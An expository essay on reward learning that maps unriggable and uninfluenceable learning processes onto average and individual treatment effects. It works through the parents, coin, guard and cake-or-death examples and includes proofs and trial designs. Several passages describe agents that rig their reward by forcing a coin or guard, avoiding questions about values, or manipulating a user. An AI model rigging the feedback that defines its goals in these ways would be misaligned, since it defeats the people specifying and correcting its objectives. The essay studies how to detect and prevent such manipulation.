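# Individual and average causal effects as tests of whether an agent manipulates its reward

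## An agent that learns its own reward, and two kinds of causal effect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A *reward function* turns what the agent did and saw into a number that the agent tries to make high. Writing a good reward function is difficult. Designers usually begin with a simple stand-in for what the user wants, watch the agent find some behaviour that scores well but isn't what the user wanted, and then revise the stand-in. Many researchers have tried to avoid this by having the agent learn the reward function too, often from a person who gives feedback while it learns.

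In most designs, the agent learns the reward function in one stage and maximises it in another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that do both at once. A person's feedback determines which behaviour will count as success, but the agent's actions affect that feedback. If one candidate reward function is easier to satisfy than the others, the agent can get more reward by influencing the feedback to favour it.

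Armstrong and colleagues proposed two conditions that rule out such pushing to different degrees. *Unriggability* means that the agent cannot shift the expected result of the learning. *Uninfluenceability* is stricter and means that the result depends only on facts the agent cannot change. Medical statisticians make a distinction that looks similar, between a drug that has no effect on average across its patients and one that has no effect on any of them. In 2020 Ryan Carey, a researcher at the University of Oxford who works on causal models of agents, suggested that the two distinctions match.

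### Learning that is really choosing

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduced the paper, begins with an example. Somebody flips a coin and leaves it on a rock, and in an hour the agent may visit it for a few minutes. The agent has to estimate the probability that the coin will show heads an hour after that. It should start at one half and then expect whichever side it last saw. This looks like learning, since the agent has a prior belief and a rule for updating it on evidence. But the agent can also turn the coin over during its visit. The updating rule stays the same and is still accurate, because an agent that leaves the coin on heads will rightly expect heads. If heads stands for an easy reward function and tails for a hard one, a reward-maximising agent will go to the rock and set the coin to heads.

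A less obvious case from the same post involves two guards, one honest and one a liar. An AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It is instructed to work out which guard is honest and, once certain, to ask that guard and take the answer as true. Suppose the AI is already almost sure that the red guard is honest and likely to say "cake", but death is much easier to supply. Becoming certain would commit it to supplying cake, so it does better to stop investigating before it is certain, or to take control of the red guard and force it to say "death". It has time to do this because it doesn't have to ask until it is certain.

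If the AI immediately asks one guard at random and believes the reply, it is following a proper learning process, even though the guard may be the liar. The reply rules out half of the possible combinations of guard and preference, so the AI has learned a fact about the world. That fact may not be the one its designers had in mind, which is a separate problem that neither of the two conditions solves.

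An agent doesn't need to be good at deceit to manipulate its reward. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It indirectly gets reward when the user enters the correct password, so it does best by giving the user the password.

### The formal set-up

On each turn the agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*. The *history* is the running record of both, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. The interaction stops after a set number of turns, and the history is then complete. A *policy* π gives the probability of each next action after any history.

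An *environment* μ gives the probability of each next observation after any history and any action. Because it covers even the actions the agent never takes, it is a complete account of how the surroundings might respond, and can be called a "possible world". The agent does not know which possible world it is in. It starts with a *prior* ξ, a probability distribution over the worlds, and updates it by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of worlds where the actual history was more likely and lowers the probability of the others.

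A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. The *learning process*, ρ, is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the correct reward function, given a complete history h. The definition is deliberately loose, so it includes both "ask the programmer" and "write your favourite reward function on the ground and then read it". The programmers choose ρ, and the agent chooses its policy π.

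An agent that maximises expected reward under these rules picks the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

The outer sum runs over complete histories, weighted by how likely the policy makes them. The inner sum runs over reward functions, weighted by how likely the learning process makes them given that history. R(h) scores the history, as in any reinforcement learning problem, but the history also affects which reward function applies, through P(R | h, ρ). A policy can therefore raise V by producing histories that score well under a given reward function, or by producing histories that make a reward function that gives higher scores more likely. The formula does not favour the first, honest method over the second.

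### A child asks its parents

Armstrong and colleagues use one small example throughout. A child wants to know whether it should become a banker or a doctor, so it asks a parent. The child has one turn and two possible actions, asking the mother or asking the father, and the possible observations are the answers "banker" and "doctor". The parent gives a definite answer, which the learning process takes as final. Becoming a banker is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 on every history and the doctor reward function gives 1.

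Each parent has one of two answers ready, "banker" or "doctor", which makes four possible worlds. Each world's label gives the mother's answer and then the father's, so in BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

| World | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| BB | banker, 10 | banker, 10 |
| BD | banker, 10 | doctor, 1 |
| DB | doctor, 1 | banker, 10 |
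| DD | doctor, 1 | doctor, 1 |

In BB and DD the parents agree, so the child gets the same answer whichever parent it asks. In BD and DB they disagree, so the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask. A child that knew it was in BD would ask the mother and get a reward of 10, and it would be odd to say that it had learned anything by doing so. Each reward function deliberately gives a fixed reward, either 10 or 1, whatever the child does, so the child's reward depends only on which function it ends up with.

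### Effects on one patient and on the average patient

The statistical half of Carey's suggestion comes from the *potential outcomes* framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain it in their textbook *Causal Inference* using Greek gods awaiting heart transplants. Zeus gets a new heart and dies within five days. If we somehow know that he would have lived without it, we can conclude that the transplant killed him. Hera also gets a new heart and survives, but she would have survived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her survival.

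Each unit (here a patient) has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The *individual treatment effect* is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). The *average treatment effect* is the mean of that difference over a population. Four members of the family in Hernán and Robins's example show how much the two effects can differ. An outcome of 1 means death and 0 means survival.

| Patient | Without transplant, Y(0) | With transplant, Y(1) | Individual effect |
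|---|---|---|---|
| Rheia | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Kronos | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Demeter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artemis | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The transplant kills Rheia and saves Kronos. Demeter lives and Artemis dies with or without it. Two of the four die if everyone has the transplant, and two die if nobody does. The average effect is therefore (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0, even though the transplant changes the outcome for two patients. In the full family of twenty, the transplant harms six and helps six, so the average is again zero.

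Hernán and Robins distinguish two null hypotheses for this reason. The null hypothesis of no average effect holds when the mean outcome is the same with and without treatment. The *sharp* causal null holds when treatment does not change anyone's outcome. The sharp null implies the average null, but the table shows that the reverse is not true.

No hospital could compile such a table, because a patient either gets the transplant or does not, and every real row is therefore missing one of the two outcomes. The individual effect depends on both, so it cannot be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Average effects can still be estimated, because the mean with treatment and the mean without can come from different people, provided treatment was assigned at random. *Causal Inference* (Wager, 2024), another textbook of that name, gives the example of Oregon's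 2008 lottery for places in its Medicaid health insurance programme. About 90,000 people entered and about 35,000 won the right to apply. The difference in mean outcomes between winners and losers is an unbiased estimate of the average effect of that right on the entrants, but the effect on any one entrant remains unknown.

The *conditional average treatment effect* falls between the two. It is the mean effect among units that share a known feature, such as patients over sixty. Researchers interested in personalised medicine often call this an individual effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, objected to this usage and showed that when an unobserved trait alters how people respond to treatment, an individual's effect need not even have the same sign as the conditional average. If Rheia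 and Kronos are the same age, the average effect for their age group is zero, which is not the effect on either of them. Using narrower groups helps only to the extent that their members respond alike.

Potential outcomes can also depend on chance, for agents as well as for patients, whereas so far each has been a fixed fact about the unit. Hernán and Robins also consider a Zeus who has a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and a 10% chance without it. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, that the effect on the same unit can vary over time, between repetitions of a study and by pure chance. Possible worlds in Armstrong and colleagues' sense can be chancy in the same way, since an environment only gives probabilities of observations. The four worlds of the parents example are not chancy, because both answers are certain in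 each.

### What would have happened in the same case

Average and individual effects also answer different kinds of causal question. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, illustrates this with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on your average winnings, because either guess wins half the time. But the flip you just lost came down tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

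The zero is an *interventional* quantity because you could find it by trying each guess on many comparable flips. The $10,000 is a *counterfactual* quantity because it compares two guesses on the same flip, and you can make only one of them. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a test for the distinction. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the separate distribution of each potential outcome, and counterfactual if it depends on how the potential outcomes are jointly distributed or on the outcomes of a particular individual.

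The average effect in the transplant table depends only on the totals of the two outcome columns. If we reshuffle the Y(1) column so that the patients who would die without the operation are also the ones who would die with it, the totals do not change and the average effect is still zero. But every individual effect is now zero as well, because individual effects depend on how the outcomes are paired within each row.

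Working out a counterfactual requires a model that represents the particular case. The usual choice is a *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it by four parts: background noise variables, the variables of interest, an equation for each variable of interest that determines it from its causes and its own noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Only the noise is random, so once its values are set, the equations determine everything else. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

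In the coin bet, the noise is the way the coin falls, and the equation for the prize is "$10,000 if the guess matches the coin, otherwise nothing". The interventional effect is the average prize over the noise when the guess is set to heads, minus the average when it is set to tails. To find the counterfactual, we infer from the lost bet that the coin fell tails, keep the coin at tails, change the guess, and read off the prize. The noise must stay fixed, and *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines a counterfactual accordingly, as the values the system takes under an intervention with the *same* noise.

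*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, describes structural models and potential outcomes as formally equivalent under some common assumptions. Both differ from a traditional causal Bayesian network, which gives each variable only a probability distribution given its causes. Everitt and colleagues note that structural models have significant benefits over such networks for analysing counterfactuals and "individual-level" effects. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts to a user to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. If the noise is held fixed, the structural model gives the opinion the same user would have had after seeing different posts.

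The parents example can be modelled in the same way. The possible world is the noise, and the equation for the learned reward function returns the mother's answer if the child asks the mother and the father's answer if the child asks the father. With the world fixed at BD, switching the child's question from one parent to the other changes the learned reward function from banker to doctor.

### Carey's guess

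In May 2020, *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compared the formalism of the *Pitfalls* paper with a related one by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In a short comment on the post, Carey wrote that it would be nice to draw out the distinction between the two conditions in more detail. His guess was that uninfluenceability seems similar to requiring "zero individual treatment effect of D on R", and that riggability would then correspond to a zero average treatment effect.

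The comment should say *un*riggability for the condition that goes with a zero average, because riggability is the name for the fault. R is the learned reward function. By D, Carey probably meant the agent's decision, although Armstrong's post uses that letter for the data from which the agent learns. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, January 2020) uses D for the decision, such as a lecturer's choice whether to put a lecture online, and the two conditions are about the decision's influence. Nobody in the thread took Carey's guess further. The other comments under *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* are about how the agent estimates its reward function and whether it has an incentive to manipulate its own beliefs.

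Carey also left open what should stand in for the patients. Possible worlds are the natural candidates. The outcome is 1 if the child learns "banker" and 0 if it learns "doctor". Asking the mother is the treatment, and asking the father is its absence. World BD then has the same row as Rheia, with an effect of +1, and DB has the same row as Kronos, with an effect of −1. BB matches Artemis, and DD matches Demeter. The patients were weighted equally in their average, but worlds can have different probabilities, so whether the +1 and the −1 cancel depends on the probabilities of BD and DB under the child's prior.

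## Zero average effect as the criterion

The mother says "banker" in worlds BB and BD, and the father says it in BB and DB. If the child asks the mother instead of the father, its probability of learning the banker reward function therefore changes by

[P(BB) + P(BD)] − [P(BB) + P(DB)] = P(BD) − P(DB).

This is the average effect of the choice under the child's prior. If the child thinks BD and DB are equally likely, the average effect is zero, and the child can't make the easier career more probable by choosing whom to ask. Unriggability extends the requirement of zero average effect to longer interactions and to any collection of reward functions.

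### The definition

Let h_n be a complete history of n turns, and let h_m be the history after m turns, where m runs from 0 (nothing has happened yet) up to n. Averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the learning process ρ gives them after h_n, gives the *expected reward function*:

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R.

The result is itself a reward function. If the banker function R_B has probability 0.7 and the doctor function R_D has 0.3, then e_ρ(h_n) is 0.7R_B + 0.3R_D.

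Armstrong and colleagues call ρ unriggable for the prior ξ if, for every history h_m, the sum

Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)

comes out the same for every policy π. The sum runs over all complete histories h_n. The factor P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) is the probability that an agent with prior ξ, having reached h_m and following π from then on, will finish with h_n. The whole sum is therefore the reward function that the agent should expect, on average, to end up with. If two policies give different answers after some history, ρ is riggable.

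The same learning process can be unriggable for one prior and riggable for another. Suppose the child is certain that it is in BD, where the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Only two histories are possible, and the sum is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if it asks the father. Asking the mother instead of the father raises the probability of "banker" from 0 to 1, which is the largest possible average effect. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ρ is not really a learning process for this prior.

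### Why the estimate behaves like an honest belief

If ρ is unriggable, the sum does not depend on the policy, so we can leave the policy out and write e_ρ(h_m) for the expected reward function part-way through. Suppose the agent now takes an action a. It will see observation o with probability P(o | h_m a, ξ), and its expected reward function will then be e_ρ(h_m a o). The average of these over the possible observations is

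Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_ρ(h_m a o) = e_ρ(h_m).

The two sides are equal because the left side is the original sum for a policy that starts with a, grouping the complete histories by their next observation. A quantity is a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Here the equation holds for every action a, so the agent cannot choose an action that makes the expected next value higher than the present one.

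Ordinary beliefs have this property when a person updates them by Bayes' rule. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the short proof. If h is a hypothesis and the observation will be either o or not-o, the expected future probability of h is

P(h | o)P(o) + P(h | not-o)P(not-o) = P(h).

This is known as conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a child is sure that its parents agree and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "banker". After it asks, the probability will be 1 with chance 0.6 and 0 with chance 0.4, which averages 0.6. Asking will certainly change the estimate, but the child cannot make it move towards "banker" on average.

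An agent with an unriggable learning process can still have a reason to investigate. In a version of the coin example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin that has already been tossed decides between two reward functions, and the agent can choose whether to look at it. If it looks, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal chances. If it doesn't, it stays undecided. The expected reward function is the same either way. Suppose the heads function pays 10 for one task, the tails function pays 1 for a different task, and the agent has time for only one of them. An agent that looks earns 5.5 on average (half of 10 plus half of 1), while an agent that doesn't look does the first task and expects 5. Looking is worth 0.5 because it helps the agent choose the right task. An agent that could turn the coin to heads would earn 10, but its learning process would be riggable.

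### Carey's correspondence made exact

Carey paired this condition with a zero average treatment effect of the agent's decision on R. To make the pairing exact, let the treatments be policies, compared two at a time, and let the units be possible worlds, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. The outcome is the expected reward function. Unriggability then requires, for every pair of policies π and π′ and every history h_m, that

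E[e_ρ(h_n) | h_m, do(π)] − E[e_ρ(h_n) | h_m, do(π′)] = 0.

Here E is the average under the agent's beliefs, do(π) means that the agent follows π from h_m onwards, and 0 is the function that assigns zero to every history. If a world is stochastic, E also averages over its randomness.

The average effect is conditional on h_m, so it can differ from the overall average effect. Suppose the child thinks BD and DB equally likely, with BB and DD ruled out, and that before it asks anyone, a neighbour truthfully mentions which parent favours banking. Always asking the mother gives "banker" half the time, as does always asking the father, so the overall average effect is zero. But once the neighbour has named the mother, asking her is certain to give "banker" and asking the father "doctor", so the definition counts the process as riggable. A comparison made at the outset would also detect this if it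 included the policy of asking whichever parent the neighbour names, which always gives "banker".

Vegetabile's objection to calling such effects "individual" also applies here, because the agent's next action can have opposite effects in two worlds that both fit everything the agent has seen so far.

The meaning of "R" in Carey's wording also matters. For example, one action might make a parent toss a coin between the two careers, while another makes the parent answer "half of each", so that the correct reward function is certain to be ½R_B + ½R_D. Switching from the first action to the second lowers the probabilities of R_B and R_D from one half each to zero, and raises the probability of the mixture from zero to one. Unriggability allows the switch because the expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D under both actions. A requirement of zero average effect on the *probability* of each reward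 function would forbid it. The two requirements coincide when R_B and R_D are the only candidates, because the expected function then determines the probability of each.

*Probabilities, weights, sums* gives a reason not to worry much about this gap. An agent that gives two reward functions a probability of one half each, and that won't learn anything more about which is right, should act the same as an agent with a single reward function that weights each by one half, because probabilities and weights enter its calculations in the same way. The two agents would act differently only if the first could learn how the parent's coin landed in time to act on it, and its gain would then be of the same kind as the 0.5 from looking at the coin.

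### Rigging at the agent's own expense

An agent with a riggable process may also take actions that look bad by every standard it might end up with. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the child who is certain of being in BD, and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother that applies whichever career turns out to be right.

| | Score under banker function | Score under doctor function | Function learned | Reward received |
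|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 more in both of the first two columns. A child that cared about either career, or about any fixed mixture of them, would ask him. But the child's reward comes from whichever function it learns, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. After a given history, one policy sacrifices reward to another if every possible outcome of the first scores lower than every possible outcome of the second, under every reward function that ρ might select. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy.

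The two-career case shows why. Suppose policy S sacrifices reward to policy T. For each reward function, we can then choose a benchmark above anything S can score and below anything T can score, such as 9.5 for banker and 0.5 for doctor in the table. T's value must exceed the average of the two benchmarks weighted by how likely T makes each function, and S's value must be below the average weighted by how likely S makes each function. If the process is unriggable, S and T make each function equally likely, so the two averages are equal. T is therefore worth more than S, and an agent that maximises value won't choose S. The argument fails in the table because the weights differ. Asking the father scores 1, above the doctor benchmark of 0.5, and asking the mother scores 9, below the banker benchmark of 9.5, but the agent's choice of parent determines which benchmark applies.

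With more reward functions, some may be mixtures of others, as in the "half of each" example. The benchmark for a mixture then has to be the same mixture of its components' benchmarks. The published proof omits the check that such benchmarks can be chosen, but for finitely many reward functions they always can, by a standard theorem about separating convex sets.

The guarantee is narrow, and Armstrong and colleagues call it only "a mild positive". An agent with an unriggable process could still score badly on one reward function and well on another, or take a risk that usually leads to bad scores on all of them.

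Their second theorem makes a stronger case for the criterion, because it applies to every riggable process, including those whose agents behave sensibly. Without the penalty, the child who is certain of BD sacrifices nothing. Each career gives a fixed reward whatever the child does, so no policy is worse than another under both reward functions. Subtracting 1 from both functions whenever the child asks the mother creates a sacrifice without changing the rule that connects answers to careers. The theorem covers changes of this kind, which Armstrong and colleagues call *relabellings*. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another, so that a mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones. A learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of it would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

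In one direction this follows from the first result, since relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable. For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues construct the harmful relabelling. They find the latest point at which the process can be rigged. There, two actions a and a′ lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. They then choose new reward functions that always score a′ exactly 1 higher than a:

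| | Score after a | Score after a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, relabelled | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, relabelled | −1 | 0 |

Action a leads to R₁ and is worth 1. Action a′ leads to R₂ and is worth 0, as is every other action. The agent takes a, although a′ scores better in both rows.

When an agent with a riggable process behaves well, the reason is the particular reward functions it is choosing between. This matters when a designer fixes the learning rule first and people supply the reward functions later. In simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent with a riggable process took a detour to hear an answer it already knew.

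### From expected evidence to expected ethics

The average criterion predates the term "unriggable". Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that gives probability one half to each of two values, baking people a cake and killing them. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which value is right.

A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth ½ × 1 by those values, or cause three deaths, worth ½ × 3, for an average of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent judge each future by the values it would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death", which averages 2, so the agent asks.

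The remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the reply will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1 and staying undecided is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cake had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get the same reply. To rule out both behaviours, Armstrong proposed a law he called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every value u and every action a, the expected future probability that u is correct must equal its present probability. The agent in the example breaks the law because it now gives cake a probability of one half but would certainly give it a probability of 1 after asking.

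Armstrong then found a case where the law holds but the agent still avoids asking about values. The agent can produce three of the easy option or one of the hard option. It doesn't know which option is which, but it will find out before it acts. If it asks about values, a reliable source will tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Asking is worth 1, because the agent will then have to do the hard thing, and not asking is worth 1.5. The law holds because cake and death each have an expected probability of one half either way. Armstrong's answer was to require conservation given any *fact*, including facts the agent doesn't yet know. Given that death is easy, asking would move the probability of death from one half to zero, which the stronger law forbids.

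The 2020 definition of unriggability falls between these two laws in strictness, since it conditions on histories. It forbids the manoeuvre if the agent can still ask after finding out which option is easy. If the agent can ask only before finding out, the problem does not show up in any history, and the process counts as unriggable. The 2015 law about facts is stricter. If the facts include which possible world the agent is in, and that world is deterministic, the law requires the agent's action to make no difference within that world, which is a condition on individual effects. Armstrong suspected in 2015 that the law might be too strong to be useful and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covered.

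Armstrong (2016) explained in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* that the weaker law is appealing because the agent can try to get more information but "can't bias the direction of the update". The same post lists unwelcome actions that satisfy the law, such as building a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. Carey commented that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already named roughly the same principle "Weak Desire Reflection". Four years later, Carey suggested the link to treatment effects.

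Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that designers would need to impose such a law. He was commenting on Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a post about agents that infer a person's reward function from the person's behaviour. Christiano agreed that learning is unbiased when it is a martingale for any sequence of actions. But he argued that the usual designs already meet this condition, because they treat a person's values as settled before the agent's first action and the person's statements as evidence of those values, so an agent that knows it forced a statement will learn nothing from it. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulated people in the way Armstrong feared, unless its designers either made the values depend on the agent's actions or directly dictated how it should update on what it observed.

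Armstrong replied that designs of the kind Christiano described are hard to achieve and that most value-learning proposals fall short of them. The 2020 formalism gives some support to both positions. Its ρ is a direct rule from histories to reward functions, which is one of the two routes to manipulation that Christiano identified, and it is also a natural way to write down "do what the programmer tells you". By 2018 Armstrong was calling the good property "unriggable", and *Reward function learning* notes that it was earlier called "unbiasable".

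### Repairing and testing a learning process

Because unriggability is an equation about averages, a designer can impose it by arithmetic. The method in *Probabilities, weights, sums* is to pick a default policy, then take the learned reward function, subtract its expected value under the agent's actual policy and add its expected value under the default. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. The expected reward function is R_B if the child asks her and ½R_B + ½R_D if it asks him. If the child asks the father, the designer adds the difference, ½R_B − ½R_D, to the reward function given by his answer. "Doctor" then leads to ½R_B + ½R_D, and "banker" leads to 1½R_B − ½R_D. These average to R_B, so the process is now unriggable. But a child whose father says "banker" ends up with a reward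 function that penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent suggested. An example by Armstrong and colleagues has the same structure.

The condition also has a practical advantage, because randomised trials can test it. An experimenter brings many comparable cases to the same history, assigns the next action at random, and compares the reward functions that the agents learn. *The Logic of Counterfactuals* (2024) shows that the average effect on a yes-or-no outcome equals the difference between two proportions, so with two careers the experimenter only needs to count. Suppose that 500 children ask their mothers and 310 hear "banker", while another 500 ask their fathers and 305 hear it. The estimated effect is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +7, so the trial rules out a large bias but not a small one.

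A measure of degree is useful because exact unriggability may be impossible to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable", and they ask whether "almost unriggable" compromises exist. The size of the average effect would be one way to measure how close a compromise is to being unriggable.

Such a trial differs from the formal definition in two ways. The definition uses the agent's own prior, whereas the trial measures how often parents disagree in the sampled families. If mothers and fathers favour banking equally often, the trial will find no effect, but a child who knows its own parents well can still rig the result. The definition also covers every history. With two actions and two observations, there are over a million histories after ten turns, so an experimenter could test only the common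 ones, and an agent looking for an advantage might aim for an untested one.

People also tend to read too much into an average. In a comment on *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary* (2026), a blog post about the assumptions behind causal estimates, a statistician complains of a "sleight of hand" in the field, including in the commenter's own textbooks. The commenter says that statisticians first insist they can estimate only the average effect, and then "carry it around as if it implied an individual effect".

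## Zero individual effect as the criterion

A child that thinks all four worlds are equally likely has an unriggable learning process, but in BD and DB its choice of parent still determines its career. The child can't take advantage of this, because it doesn't know which parent to favour.

Very little information would make the average effect nonzero. A neighbour's remark was enough in the earlier example, and *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a blog post on how the two conditions are related, describes a case where the child finds a parent's diary before it asks anyone. Suppose the diary is the mother's and makes it 90% likely that she would say "banker", while the father is still 50% likely to say it. Asking her instead of him now raises the chance of "banker" by 0.4. The average effect was zero only because BD and DB were equally likely, and almost any information about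 the parents would make those probabilities unequal.

Now suppose the parents agreed on a career for the child beforehand. The child then learns as much from the diary about the father's answer as about the mother's. Its estimate rises to 90%, but it still gains nothing by choosing which parent to ask, and no further discovery about its parents could change this. The strongest argument for requiring uninfluenceability is that designers rarely know what an agent will find out, so a guarantee that depends on the agent's ignorance may not last.

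### A reward function fixed by the world

An early version of the definition appeared in 2017 in the blog post *Uninfluenceable learning agents*. It models the agent's surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a system with a hidden state that changes with each action and that the agent sees only through its observations. A learning process is *initial-state determined* if the agent's uncertainty about the correct reward function comes entirely from its uncertainty about the state before its first action. The agent's actions can reveal that initial state but cannot change it.

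In the post's example, the agent can wait for a human to choose between two reward functions, or it can pick one at random itself. Each function has a probability of one half either way. A learning process that accepts either choice is therefore unriggable, although an impatient agent would pick at random to avoid consulting the human. The 2017 definition excludes this process and allows one that learns only from the human.

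To get this result, the definition has to treat the human's coming choice as part of the initial state, so it allows any redescription of the system that is *counterfactually equivalent* to the original. *Counterfactuals on POMDP* explains that the two descriptions must agree about what the agent would have seen if it had acted differently, given what it did see. Writing the human's choice into the initial state passes this test. The other process would be initial-state determined only under a description in which the human's choice and the agent's random pick always match. That description fails the test, because an agent that waited could infer how its random pick would have come out, which it can't do in the original system.

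The 2020 definition by Armstrong and colleagues uses possible worlds instead of hidden states. Let η be a rule that gives the probability P(R | η, μ) that R is the correct reward function in world μ. The learning process ρ takes a history as its input, whereas η takes a world. The agent never sees the world directly, but it has beliefs about it, and these turn η into a rule for histories:

P(R | h_n, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ).

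The process ρ is *uninfluenceable* for the prior ξ if some η makes this equal to P(R | h_n, ρ) for every reward function R and every complete history h_n. The agent then learns about its reward function only by learning about which world it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. After a partial history h_m, the probability that an agent following policy π should expect to end up giving to R is

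Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ).

If we sum over histories first, each world μ contributes P(R | η, μ) multiplied by the agent's expected future probability of μ. By conservation of expected evidence, this expected future probability equals the present one, P(μ | h_m, ξ), whatever the policy. The whole expression therefore reduces to

Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) × P(R | η, μ),

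which does not contain π. The expected reward function is the average of the candidates under these probabilities, so it doesn't depend on π either.

The derivation shows that the probability of each individual reward function stays constant, which is slightly stronger than unriggability. Switching from a parent who tosses a coin to one who answers "half of each" therefore violates uninfluenceability but not unriggability.

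### Parents who agree, and parents who might not

Armstrong and colleagues apply the definition to two priors for the parents example. The first prior gives BB and DD probability one half each, so the parents are certain to agree. Let η assign the banker reward function, R_B, to BB and the doctor function to DD. If either parent says "banker", only BB remains possible, and the formula gives R_B a probability of 1, as the child's learning process does. The answer "doctor" works the same way. The process is uninfluenceable because asking a parent only tells the child which of the two worlds it was already in.

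The second prior gives each of the four worlds a probability of one quarter. We already know that the process is unriggable for this prior. To show that it is influenceable, suppose a suitable η exists, and let x be the probability that η gives to R_B in world BD.

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain and are equally likely. The child is certain of R_B, so the average of P(R_B | η, BB) and x = P(R_B | η, BD) must be 1. Neither probability can exceed 1, so x = 1. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain, and the child is certain of R_D. The average of x and P(R_B | η, DD) must be 0, so x = 0. Since x can't be both 0 and 1, no such η exists.

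This argument does not require equal weights, only a prior that gives BD a probability above zero. A mirror image of it works for DB. The process is unriggable whenever BD and DB are equally likely, but it is uninfluenceable only when both are impossible.

### Carey's correspondence for individual effects

BD and DB are also the two worlds in which the choice of parent has an individual effect, as Carey's guess would predict. The match is exact under two assumptions. First, each world is deterministic, so the world and the agent's policy together determine the complete history. (Randomised policies can be ignored because they only mix deterministic ones.) Second, every complete history leaves the agent certain of one reward function. Each world then has one potential outcome for each policy, as a patient has one for each treatment.

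Suppose first that, within each possible world, every policy leads to the same reward function, and let η assign each world its reward function. In every world that remains possible after a given history, the actions in that history produce it, so that world leads to the reward function the agent has just learned. This η therefore reproduces ρ, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Suppose the process is uninfluenceable, and in some possible world one policy leads to R₁ and another leads to R₂. After the first policy, the agent is certain of R₁. An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if each of them is 1, so η must give R₁ a probability of 1 in this world. By the same argument, η gives R₂ a probability of 1 there, so R₁ and R₂ are the same function. In Hernán and Robins's terms, uninfluenceability is the sharp null hypothesis, with possible worlds in place of patients. No experiment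 can confirm it directly, because data from different cases can at best put bounds on individual effects.

The match can fail if a world leaves some outcomes to chance. Suppose there is only one possible world and one parent, who tosses a coin when the child asks. The child has no choice and so has no influence. But the process doesn't satisfy the 2020 definition, because η has to give the same probabilities after both answers when there is only one world. We can repair this by splitting the world into two, one for each way the coin might land.

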